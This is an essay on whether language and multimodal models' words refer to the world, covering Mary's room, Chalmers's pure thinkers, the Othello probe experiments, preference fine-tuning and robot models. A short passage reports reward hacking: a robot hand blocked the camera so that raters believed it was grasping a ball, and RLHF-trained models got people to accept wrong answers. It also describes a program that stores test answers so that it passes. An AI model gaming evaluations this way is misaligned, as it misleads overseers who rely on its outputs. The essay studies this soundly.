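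Critics say the Venus example supports Jackson. "The morning star" picks out Venus by its visibility at dawn and "the evening star" by its visibility at dusk, which are different facts about the planet. If Mary's new concept picks out her brain state by how it feels, the feeling seems to be a further fact about that state. Loar answered that a phenomenal concept picks out an experience directly, without using any further property. The central question in the dispute is whether Mary could learn something as substantial as what red looks like by gaining a concept that works this way.

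Derek Ball raised a different objection in 2009, based on externalism. Putnam could refer to beeches without being able to recognise one, so Mary in her room can presumably refer to the experience of red by relying on people who have had it. If so, she already has the concept, so gaining it can't be what changes when she leaves. A defender can reply that there are two ways to have a concept, and that Mary had it only through other people before she left. Jackson later gave up his argument and accepted physicalism.

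All three replies imply that reading couldn't have given Mary what she got from seeing red, but unlike Jackson, they deny that her books left out a fact. If one of them is right, text could in principle carry all the facts about red, and a reader could still lack an ability, an acquaintance or a way of thinking about those facts. What the reader lacks needn't come from a red object. A dream in colour might have taught Mary as much as seeing a tomato.

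### Which concepts need senses?

Mary has several senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) asks what thought would be possible for a being that had never had any. He is replying to the argument that language models don't think because they lack senses and real thought requires them.

The philosopher Avicenna described something close to such a being in the eleventh century. His floating man comes into existence fully formed in empty air, with his sight covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm that he exists. The floating man has senses that he isn't using. Chalmers goes further and imagines a *pure thinker*, which has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and then prove that there are infinitely many primes.

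Chalmers argues that this seems conceivable, and that what seems conceivable is possible unless something counts against it. He then considers possible objections and finds that each supports only a weaker claim. Some concepts, such as that of red, may consist partly of sensory states, but there is little reason to think that the concept of two does. Putnam's examples show that thinking about water requires a connection to water, but not that thinking about numbers requires a connection to anything. Research on the body's role in thought supports only the claim that some thinking depends on the body.

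The argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that conceivability is a guide to possibility, and Chalmers calls it far from conclusive. Thinking may have some hidden requirement that we can't discover by imagining cases. The argument also has limited implications for computers, because Chalmers takes pure thinkers to be conscious. If they are possible, that would show that thought doesn't require senses, but it could still require consciousness.

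Unlike pure thinkers, language models receive and produce text. Chalmers says that whether this counts as a sense depends on whether a sense requires input from outside, rich experience, or picture-like representation. A text-trained model has the first. He therefore adds a *thinker/talker*, which has no sense beyond the ability to take in and produce language, and asks what it could think about.

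| Concepts | Pure thinker | Thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| "two", "and", "cause" | yes | yes |
| "water", "Obama" | only by a description | yes, through other people's words |
| "that" for a perceived object | no | only by taking up another speaker's "that" |
| "red", "loud", "painful" | structure at most | partly, through structure and reliance on others |
| "walking", "dancing" | structure at most | partly |

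On this account, "bird" should belong with "water". A thinker/talker could use the word to think about birds because its history leads back to them, as Mandelkern and Linzen argued about the name "Peano". The thinker/talker could also refer to red, reason about it and know that it is closer to orange than to blue, but like Mary in her room, it would only partly grasp the concept.

The maps of colour words made by people born blind show how much someone can learn about a colour's place among the others without seeing it. A blind physicist who has studied light for forty years can explain why a cardinal's feathers are red, while a sighted three-year-old can recognise red and knows how it looks. It may be more accurate to say that each has something the other lacks than to say that the child has the whole concept of "red" and the physicist has only part of it, which would follow if having the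 whole concept required having seen the colour.

Chalmers claims that language models' lack of senses doesn't show that they can't think. He doesn't claim that they do think, and he sets aside other objections, such as that models have no consciousness or no intention to communicate. Adding cameras might give a model full possession of "red", but only if the camera's input came with experience, which he says is far from obvious.

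### When a model describes how red looks

A text-trained model can write that red looks warm, that it seems to come forward from the page, or that no description does it justice. The causal path suggests how the model could do this without any experience of its own. People who saw red wrote such sentences, training made similar ones more probable, and the model produced one in response to a prompt. The sentences therefore may not be a sign that something in the model resembles seeing red.

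When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 why it had given an instruction manual a certain number of colours, its answer began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". The model accepted only text, so it hadn't seen any manuals. A sighted participant had given much the same answer from experience. Xu and colleagues repeatedly got responses from other models of about the same period stating that the models had no body. Fine-tuning can make either kind of answer more likely, so a denial of experience is no more trustworthy than a claim to have it.

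Bayes' rule shows how much such a sentence should change anyone's mind:

odds of experience after the report = odds before × P(report if there is experience) ÷ P(report if there is none)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has experiences. They think it would produce a vivid description of red 95% of the time if it had experiences and 90% of the time if it didn't, because its training text is full of such descriptions. Seeing the model produce one raises the odds from 1:9 to about 1.06:9, and the probability from 10% to about 10.5%. If the two percentages were equal, the description wouldn't change the probability.

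The same calculation applies to a skilled human writer. Someone born blind could write a moving account of a red sunset using phrases from novels, and the quality of the writing wouldn't be evidence that they had seen one. When a child at the window says that the cardinal looks red, we rely on much more than the words to conclude that the child is having an experience. The child has eyes and a brain like ours, and turned towards the bird before speaking. Children learn the words for experiences from other people too, so borrowing vocabulary doesn't discredit what someone says.

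Finding out where a sentence came from weakens it as evidence that the speaker has an experience, but isn't evidence that the speaker lacks one. An actor who says "My tooth hurts" because it is in the script tells the audience nothing about his teeth, but he may still have toothache. Likewise, human writers can be the source of everything a model says about red whether or not the model experiences anything. In the calculation above, discounting the report entirely returns the estimate to its starting figure of 10%, not to zero. That starting figure should come from theories of consciousness, which disagree about whether a system like this could have experiences.

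Better evidence would have to be a report that the training text doesn't explain. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner suggested in 2017 that researchers could keep a system from learning what people say about consciousness and then see whether it came up with such ideas unprompted. A model trained on human writing doesn't meet this condition, and filtering its corpus would be hard because most writing mentions how things look and feel. Researchers could also change a state inside a model and check whether its reports change to match. That could show that a report depends on the model's current state as well as on what people once wrote, but a thermostat's reading also depends on its current state, and few people think thermostats have feelings.

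## A board-game model and a fine-tuned chatbot: what training selects for

Smoke over a wood carries information about fire, because fires cause smoke and little else does. But smoke can't be wrong. If it came from a film crew's machine, the mistake is made by the walker who calls the fire brigade. A child who calls a butterfly a bird has also made a mistake, so the brain state behind the word must have something that smoke lacks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) considers a sceptic who applies this point to language models. The sceptic argues that a network that predicts its data well will contain states that correlate with whatever produced the data, but that the correlation alone doesn't make those states *about* anything.

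Many philosophers think the missing condition is a selection history, in which evolution or learning kept the state because of what it did. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea developed this idea from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that thumps without pumping malfunctions.

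Edge-detecting neurons in the visual cortex are the standard example from the brain. Evolution kept them because firing at edges helped animals find food and avoid obstacles, so detecting edges is their function. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, three black discs with wedges missing make people see a white triangle whose sides aren't on the page. Some of these neurons fire in response to the missing sides. They obey the laws of physics, as smoke does, but they misrepresent the page, because their function is to fire when there is an edge.

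The theories disagree about how to work out what a state represents. A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a small pellet. Millikan looks to the condition that made snapping useful in the past, so on her view the frog's state represents food and the pellet causes an error. Neander came to think that it represents something small, dark and moving, in which case the state is correct about the pellet even though the pellet isn't food. Dretske stressed learning within a single life. Shea counts learning from feedback alongside evolution, which makes his theory the easiest to apply to a trained network.

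### A model that learned only Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game can be written as a list of the squares played, such as "F5, D6, C3". The list doesn't show which colour is on which square, and a disc can change colour many times.

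Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model only on such lists. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from more than 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training, and 0.01% of the time after training on the random games. Memorisation couldn't explain the result, because a model trained without a quarter of the possible games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

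The causal path behind the random games is short and completely known. The program kept a board in memory, used it to determine which moves were legal, picked one, and wrote down the square. Training then adjusted the weights to make the token for that square more probable. No one had to notice anything or decide whether to mention it. The moves so far also determine the position of every disc, whereas no description of a bird at a feeder determines everything about the bird.

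The researchers looked for the board inside the model using *probes*, small separate programs that try to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. They trained one probe per square to classify it as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained model and 26.2% of the time on an untrained one. The untrained model is a necessary baseline because even a random network passes on some information about its input, and a powerful probe might compute part of the board itself. Simpler probes, which could only add up weighted numbers, did little better than guessing.

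Neel Nanda and colleagues explained this in 2023 by showing that the simple probes worked well when they had to distinguish "mine" (the discs of the player about to move) from "yours" (the opponent's). Researchers had chosen the categories black and white, but "mine" and "yours" are more convenient for a model that predicts both players' moves, because the same rule then gives the legal moves on every turn.

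A successful probe shows that a state carries information, but the model might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal numbers until the probes classified one disc as the other colour, then let the model continue. Its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. They did so even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model couldn't have been relying on a memorized similar game. The internal board was a cause of the predictions, much as the cardinal at the feeder was a cause of what the child said.

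Coelho Mollo and Millière argue tentatively that in cases like this one, training on prediction alone can give a state the function of tracking something outside the text. Training kept the internal board because it improved predictions, which it did by matching the real board. A state with this function can also be wrong. If the state for a square corresponds to "mine" when the disc is the opponent's, it has failed to perform its function, and the model may predict an illegal move.

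The real board in this case was a pattern in a computer's memory. Training would have had the same effect on the weights if the same lists had come from a tournament hall, so the model's states are better described as representing positions in the game than wooden discs. Unlike a bird, a position is fully defined by the rules, which is one reason Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this argument to a few domains.

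### Which differences does prediction preserve?

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can predict almost perfectly even when its internal map is badly flawed. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always produced legal turns and found routes between pairs of places they hadn't seen together in training. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over others. Closing about 1% of the streets cut one model's success rate from nearly 100% to 67%.

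They also tested Othello models. The one trained on random games passed their consistency tests, while the one trained on championship games did much worse. Strong players avoid most bad positions, so a model trained on their games gets little practice in telling those positions apart.

In a further study in 2025, Vafa and other colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to reconstruct the board. When a model got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one. This suggests that the original training had preserved the differences between boards that affect the next move and neglected others.

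In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) asks when learning to predict the next token selects for states that track the world, and starts by splitting the lowest loss a predictor can achieve into parts. A standard way to do this is

H(T | M) = H(T | W) + I(T; W | M)

T is the next token, W is the state of the world, and M is the model's internal state, which records some features of W and drops the rest. H(T | M) is the lowest average loss a predictor can reach using only M. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about T that would remain even if the predictor had access to W, and the second is the extra loss from the features M drops.

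Suppose two boards are equally common. The first allows only the moves C4 and D3, the second allows only C4 and E3, and a program picks between the legal moves at random. A model that distinguishes the boards gives each legal move a probability of ½, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that treats them as the same board can do no better than ½ for C4 and ¼ for each of the others, which gives an average loss of about 1.04. The difference of 0.35 is what training can gain by separating the boards. If both boards allowed the same two moves, there would be nothing to gain, though a human player would see at a glance that the boards were different. (The difference might affect later moves, but the model processes the whole list again at each turn and could work it out then.)

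Likewise, predicting text gives a model no reason to separate two species of bird that people write about in exactly the same way.

### Fine-tuning for true answers

In 2021, before ChatGPT, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* that a base model can't represent concrete things such as birds, because its only tasks are linguistic. He thought chatbots had a better claim to represent such things, because they may have tasks that concern the world outside language, such as helping someone choose a restaurant. He also thought they could acquire concepts from the people who talk to them, as Putnam acquired the concept "beech" from people who could recognise one.

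Coelho Mollo and Millière gave selection a larger role. Their 2023 preprint already combined causal links with history, and the final version, which Coelho Mollo and Millière published in February 2026, sets out separate arguments for fine-tuning and for prediction alone. The argument from fine-tuning, applied to birds, runs as follows:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried this information.
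2. People who had dealt with birds wrote the training text, so a model's states can carry information about birds.
3. Fine-tuning for accuracy keeps the states that help to produce true answers, and which answers about birds are true depends on birds.
4. So some of the states in a fine-tuned chatbot refer to birds.

The third step depends on what happens in fine-tuning. In a common method called direct preference optimisation, a rater compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Training then reduces the loss

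L = −ln σ(β[ln(p(A) ÷ p₀(A)) − ln(p(B) ÷ p₀(B))])

where A is the answer the rater preferred, B is the other one, p is the probability the model now gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The constant β sets how strongly the method reacts to changes from p₀, and σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the question is whether northern cardinals migrate, and the rater prefers "No" to "Yes". At the start, p equals p₀ for both answers, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the probability of "No" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.22 with β set to 1. Both answers are good English, and the rater chose between them because of a fact about cardinals. This is how facts about the world are supposed to influence what training selects.

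Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a fairly minor procedure and isn't what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether its states are about anything, since simple animals have internal states that represent things and a complicated machine might have none.

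They also accept that if an untrained network's random weights happened to match a finished chatbot's exactly, the network would produce the same answers, but its states would refer to nothing. Søgaard found a very similar consequence absurd in the case of a base model and an identical chatbot.

### Frogs, flies and settlers on Mars

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) argues that selection can't connect a chatbot to the world the way it connected frogs to flies. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry. Flies both trigger the detector and keep the frog alive, and the frog encounters them through the same body in both cases. In fine-tuning, the model produces text, a rater compares it with her own beliefs, and only her score affects the model. The rater has interacted with the world and the model hasn't, so on this view the model's connection to the world derives from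 hers.

Cojocariu describes the standard a chatbot must meet as linguistic adequacy. This does not fit easily with the question about cardinals, where both answers were equally adequate as language. He grants that raters care about facts, but points out that they apply this standard to a piece of text. A teacher who marks an essay on Babylon and returns only a grade does the same, and the essay is still about Babylon even though the pupil's connection to the city is also borrowed from other people.

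He also distinguishes *causal ancestry* from *causal coupling*. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, because it stops responding when the fly leaves. Fires are among the remote causes in a model's ancestry, but putting out a fire changes nothing in the model. He illustrates the difference with imaginary settlers who take a chatbot to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a place where they would die without a suit. The chatbot keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

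A real chatbot would probably avoid this mistake if the settlers told it where they were, since people on Earth have written a great deal about the Martian atmosphere. The example works better for changes that nobody has written about. Even then, it shows only that a model can go out of date, not that its words fail to refer. A model may describe an extinct species as living, but a researcher who has spent the winter at a polar station may also believe the species is living, and her belief is false because it is about that species. Similarly, the advice about fresh air is bad on Mars only if "outside" and "air" stand for something.

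Cojocariu's deeper reason is his view that a learner must first build up experience of dogs, then absorb the word "dog" into that experience, and only later use the word in general statements such as "Dogs are mammals". A model begins with the general statements, and he thinks no later training can supply the first two stages. If he is right, the two-condition argument fails whatever the raters do. But his evidence that children follow this order doesn't show that reference is impossible without it. Anyone who accepts that Izzy, inside his sensory deprivation chamber, refers to Peano has already rejected the claim that this order is necessary.

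There is still a real difference between ancestry and coupling. A text-trained model depends entirely on indirect links, and Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call this a substantial difference.

### Birds, or what raters believe about birds?

Suppose the next question is whether parent birds will abandon a chick that a person has touched. Many people believe they will, though most birds don't. A rater who shares this belief will prefer the false answer, and direct preference optimisation will then favour it just as it favoured the truth about cardinals, because the formula includes which answer the rater preferred but not what birds do.

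In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of answers about birds, each pair has one true answer and one false one. The raters choose the true answer in 950 pairs. They choose the false one in 20 pairs because they share a mistaken belief, and in 30 because a rater was tired or clicked the wrong button. The table compares two possible internal states, one that tracks the facts and one that tracks what the raters believe.

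| Pairs of answers | Number | Ratings matched by tracking facts | Ratings matched by tracking beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the true answer | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Raters share a false belief | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Raters slip at random | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 970 |

Tracking beliefs does slightly better than tracking facts, which doesn't do better in any row. A model can gain this advantage only if it has information about what people tend to get wrong, but a model trained on the web has plenty.

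Whether this defeats the argument depends on how far back an explanation of the state's survival should go. Training kept the state because the chatbot's answers got good ratings. They got good ratings because they matched the raters' beliefs, and for the 950 pairs the raters held those beliefs because of what birds are like. Coelho Mollo and Millière need the explanation to go back as far as the birds themselves. The frog case supports them less than it seems to, because the fly itself provided the benefit, and being small, dark and moving was only a sign of it. For the chatbot, approval provides the benefit, and the birds are one step further back in the explanation.

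They could also point out that developers ask for accurate answers and can replace raters or rewrite their instructions when users complain about mistakes. This gives the birds a second way to affect which states survive. It works well for migration, which anyone can look up, but badly for mistakes that raters, developers and users all share.

Misrepresentation was supposed to be the test of a theory of representation, but it gives no clear result here. The state behind the answer about the chick has failed if its function is to track birds, but succeeded if its function is to track what raters accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's states may have contents that don't match human concepts, and "what people will accept about birds" could be one such content. The most defensible conclusion is that fine-tuning supports reference to birds where the raters' judgements depend closely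 on birds, and supports it less as that dependence weakens.

In practice, training on human judgements can reward behaviour that only looks correct. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp a ball using people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, and raters rewarded it because they believed it was grasping the ball. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found something similar with language models in 2024. After training on human feedback, a model was no better at difficult questions, but people with limited time accepted its wrong answers more often.

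### Running the code and measuring the feather

Developers can base some rewards on automatic checks instead of people's opinions. If the task is to write a program that sorts a list, a computer can run the program and check the result. The table compares four ways of checking an answer.

| Method of checking | What the reward directly depends on | What could earn a reward wrongly |
|---|---|---|
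| A rater's memory | what the rater believes | a popular mistake |
| A rater with a field guide | what the guide's authors recorded | an error in the guide |
| Running a program | whether the program passes the tests | a program written to fit the tests |
| A colour meter held against a feather | light reflected from the feather | a dyed feather or a faulty meter |

When the reward comes from running the code, nobody's belief about the program affects it. If the program crashes, the reward is zero, even if a rater is sure that the program works. A state that survives this training is therefore much more likely to track what programs do than what people think of them. But the reward still depends on the tests, which may not cover everything the program should do. If they use only three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one will pass, and training will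 favour it as much as a program that can sort any list.

Measurements could be used to check a model's use of "red", just as running code is used to check programs. Suppose a model receives written descriptions of thousands of feathers, predicts the colour of each, and gets a reward when the prediction agrees with a meter. The feather would then cause the error signal, as the cardinal does when a child expects a blue jay. The model would still be unable to see the feather, but the feather's actual colour would determine which of the model's states training preserved, even if every birdwatcher was wrong about that colour.

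Most facts about birds are hard to check this way. To learn whether cardinals migrate, someone had to ring the birds or follow them for years. A model trained with both ratings and automatic checks is therefore likely to have states that survived training for different reasons. A state used in debugging may have survived because of how programs run, while the state behind its answer about the chick survived because of what people think.

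### What kind of understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding that internal evidence could support. *Conceptual understanding* requires an internal state that connects the many ways one thing can appear. *State-of-the-world understanding* requires the connections between such states to match particular facts and to change when those facts change. *Principled understanding* requires a compact mechanism that replaces a long list of memorised cases.

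The Othello model has a good claim to the first two within its tiny world. It has an internal state that corresponds to whose disc is on a square, whatever sequence of moves put it there, and that state changes as the game goes on. The third is less certain. A network trained on arithmetic sometimes relies on memorised examples for a long time before it suddenly begins to solve new ones, which researchers call *grokking*. By most measures, the network becomes simpler when this happens, as one would expect if a rule had replaced a list of memorised answers. The taxi models' trouble with closed streets suggests the opposite, since a driver who knew the street plan could have found another route.

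The evidence for conceptual understanding is strongest in a chatbot. Beckmann and Queloz cite a state that becomes active for the word "eye" in several languages, for the punctuation marks that stand for eyes in typed faces, and for code that draws eyes. They also note that when researchers strengthened Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge pattern enough, the model described itself as the bridge. The model was misapplying a concept, which smoke can't do. But these findings concern what a state does now, and on the two-condition view, reference also depends on why training kept that state.

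Evidence from inside a model is also easy to overinterpret. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for inferring beliefs and intentions from internal states are too fragile to rely on alone, and that researchers should anchor them in behaviour. The Othello experiments did this by changing the model's internal representation of the board and measuring the effect on its moves. The equivalent test for a chatbot would be to find the internal state that corresponds to "cardinals don't migrate", reverse it, and see whether the model also gives different advice about filling a feeder in January.

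## Models that receive images or control robots

Suppose the birdwatcher mounts a camera beside her feeder and a male cardinal lands in front of it. Sunlight reflects off the feathers, passes through the lens and falls on a sensor, a grid of light detectors behind red, green and blue filters. Software in the camera converts the detectors' signals into pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. A blue jay would have produced different numbers, without anyone having to describe the bird.

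Many language models that accept pictures use an *image encoder*, a neural network that turns pixels into vectors. A common design cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and each patch consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and adds information from the other patches layer by layer, so the vector for a patch of red feathers can come to encode that the red belongs to a bird. In LLaVA, an openly available model that *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* describes, a small extra network then converts these vectors into ones the language model can process. The language model processes them together with the vectors for a question such as "What bird is this?"

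Patch vectors don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so they can preserve a shade of red that has no name. The picture also includes the snow around the bird. Colour constancy requires this surrounding information, which a single colour code leaves out.

The system also has to learn which pictures go with which words. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned this from captioned pictures by a method much like the one used for the head-camera models. In simplified form, the loss for one picture is

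L = −ln[e^s₁ ÷ (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)]

where s₁ is the similarity between the picture's vector and that of its own caption, and s₂ to sₙ are its similarities to the captions of other pictures. Suppose a photograph of the cardinal scores 4 with "cardinal in the snow", 2 with "a red barn" and 0 with "a sleeping dog". The loss is −ln(54.6 ÷ 63.0), or about 0.14, and training lowers it by moving the picture closer to its own caption and further from the others. If the person who posted the picture had mistakenly written "house finch", training would have moved it towards that phrase.

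### What people still decide

A photograph can record things the photographer never noticed, such as a second bird in the hedge, but people still choose most of what a training collection contains. They photograph the bright male cardinal more than the brown female, delete blurred shots and post few pictures of an empty feeder. These choices produce a photographic version of reporting bias. A motion-triggered camera would avoid some of them, though someone still has to decide where to put it.

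Captions link a model to the world through text, so they leave out details as other text does. Developers can partly make up for this by commissioning more detailed descriptions. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a model that creates and edits video, reports that the model's audio and video training data had text captions at several levels of detail.

In their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the link from the world to a training picture depends on the people who take the photographs. They add that a picture may still give a model more direct access than words do to properties such as shape. For example, a picture of a beak shows the beak's outline.

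### Which leading models learn from pictures and sound

European Union rules require developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary must list the types of content but need only give the size of each type within broad ranges, partly to protect trade secrets.

According to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes Gemini 3.5 Flash, learned from web documents, code, images, audio and video in the long first stage of training. The images include photographs and diagrams, and the audio includes speech and sound effects. For GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach users in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT 6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists text, images, video and audio among the private datasets that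 the company obtained from third parties. Swiss AI (2026), a smaller developer, reports training its open model Apertus 1.5 on between 1 million and 1 billion images, some with accompanying text and some without.

The phrase "text-trained model" therefore doesn't fit these systems. But readers can't tell from the summaries how much images contributed to a particular answer. If GPT-6 Astra produces "Cardinals are red", the sentence could come from text, photographs or both. Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Xu and colleagues found the largest gains from image training in features related to sight, while Marjieh and colleagues found no special gain for colour.

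### How similar are vision models and text-trained models?

Adding images may make less difference than one would expect if text has already led a language model to arrange its representations much as a vision model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that when Jiaang Li and colleagues aligned the vectors of language models with those of vision models, the match improved as the models got larger. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that training just a linear map from a vision model to a language model was often enough to produce accurate captions.

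In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. Using about a thousand captioned pictures, they compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the highest overlap was only about 1.6 neighbours out of ten (a score of 0.16), compared with about 0.1 out of ten expected by chance.

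With so few pictures, two models can also score well on the test by agreeing only roughly. Among a thousand mixed pictures, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a cardinal are probably other birds, so the models can agree just by separating birds from buildings. Among a million, the picture's nearest neighbours might be other cardinals on snowy branches, while the caption's nearest neighbours would depend on whether the writer mentioned the snow.

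*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* raises a different objection, that similarity between two sets of vectors is only a correlation, whereas Harnad asked for a causal connection between symbols and things.

### Tracing the path from a scene to a word

In that study, the researchers looked for a causal connection in the models they had trained with separate tokens for things and for spoken words. The tokens for things came from notes in transcripts of conversations with young children, such as "dog is barking". In one test, the model received a note that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this". The researchers measured the *surprisal* of "book", which is the negative logarithm of its probability, and then replaced the book in the note with other things. They did this for 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each.

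A matching note helped transformers, the design behind most current language models, and the newer Mamba-2, but hardly helped LSTMs, an older design. The researchers think this is because LSTMs compress earlier input and can't retrieve particular items from it.

They then searched a 12-layer transformer for the parts responsible. An *attention head* is a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to a later one. On average, about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from the token for the thing in the scene to the position where the model predicted the word. Switching off these heads raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 4.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, switching off the original heads typically made the right word less than half as probable.

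In this version, the scenes were notes that someone had typed, so the heads connected symbols to other symbols. A second version used photographs and people's questions and answers about them. Its image encoder had learned from pictures without captions. For the mismatched condition, an image generator replaced the named object. The matching picture again made the word less surprising, but the effect was smaller than with the notes. Switching off the heads that carried information from the object's patches raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

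This is good evidence that part of a photograph can cause a model to produce a word. It also weakens the reply in the *Categorical Analysis* that people supply the model's representation of the scene, because although people took the photographs, light from the objects produced the patterns in the pixels. Some doubt remains about larger models, since the researchers found similar heads in LLaVA but haven't yet systematically tested what happens without them in a model that large.

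### The sensorigraph

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine the best possible recordings, made by a brain implant, the *sensorigraph*, that records everything its host senses and every movement the host makes. Millions of people receive one at birth. Researchers then train a network, the *S-model*, to predict the next few seconds of a recording from what came before. The trained model could continue any recording indefinitely, and nobody could distinguish the sights, sounds and movements it invented from real ones.

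The S-model's word "bird" would be connected to the look of birds, their songs and the feel of their feathers, so its sensorimotor grounding would be complete. But the S-model, like a text-trained model, would have processed only records of other people's encounters with birds. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the case to confirm that sensorimotor grounding isn't enough for reference. They place text, captioned pictures and sensorigraph recordings on a continuum, according to how much information about the world each contains. Cojocariu, who rejects their solution to the grounding problem, agrees that only referential grounding connects a state to things in the world.

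However, the recordings, unlike text, don't depend on a writer's choice of how to report events, and this matters for selection. Suppose the S-model predicts that the bird will stay on the feeder, but in the recording it flies away. The bird caused this error through its effect on the host's eyes. A state that tracks birds would reduce such errors, so training would tend to keep it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly that an Othello model's states can be about the board, and the same reasoning seems to apply to the S-model and birds. If so, the S-model's states may refer after all, because of how training selected them and not because of their links to sensory states.

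The recordings also contain the results of experiments, such as what the bird did after a host tapped the glass. The S-model can learn from thousands of such taps, but it can't find out what would happen in a situation no host ever tried.

### Are images or bodies enough for reference?

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that receiving images and having a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They argue that neither is necessary because a fine-tuned chatbot can meet their conditions for reference with text alone. Anyone who rejects the argument from fine-tuning can also reject the claim that images and a body are unnecessary.

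They use CLIP to argue that images aren't sufficient. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and they see no obvious way for this training to give its states a function that concerns the world. This is hard to reconcile with their view of the Othello model, which was trained only to make correct predictions. If tracking the board could become a function of that model's states, tracking birds could become a function of CLIP's states, because it should help match bird pictures to captions. They could reply that Othello's rules leave less room for shortcuts, while CLIP might often succeed by associating bird feeders in pictures with the word "bird". This would make CLIP a doubtful case, but it wouldn't show that CLIP's states fail to refer.

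Their example of a body that adds nothing is SayCan, a robot system from 2022. A language model divided an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", which other software carried out. If the robot dropped the apple, the language model didn't change. Its outputs were also goals such as "pick up the apple", which can't be false the way a statement such as "the apple is on the table" can.

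By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that words refer to things for an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a simulated room in 2020. The agent turned towards an unfamiliar object and received a text such as "This is a dax". The researchers then moved the objects around, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it if it succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the agent's word "dax" refers to an object in the virtual room because what the agent learned depended on picking up the right object.

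### Robots and failed grasps

Google now offers both robot planners like the one in SayCan and models that control movement directly. Google DeepMind (2026) announced its latest versions in July 2026, including one that controls whole humanoid robots. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes text, images, video and audio as input and produces only text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). A separate model controls the movements, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. Unlike SayCan's language model, the planner receives images, so it could make a new plan in response to an apple on the floor.

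Models that produce movements are called *vision-language-action models*. One of them, also from Google DeepMind (2026), is small enough to run on the robot itself. Its model card lists three inputs: an instruction, pictures from the robot's viewpoint, and numbers for *proprioception*, the robot's readings of its own body, such as its joint positions. The model outputs numbers that move the robot. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), an earlier report on the series, argues that a robot must go beyond passively understanding the physical world and learn actions that directly affect it.

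What such training selects for depends on the method. In *imitation learning*, a person guides a robot through a task and the model learns to predict the person's movements. The error signal then depends on what the person did, much as a language model's error signal depends on what a writer wrote. The objects still have some influence, because developers can discard demonstrations that failed. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot makes its own attempts. A simple version changes the probability of the movements it tried in proportion to

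R − b

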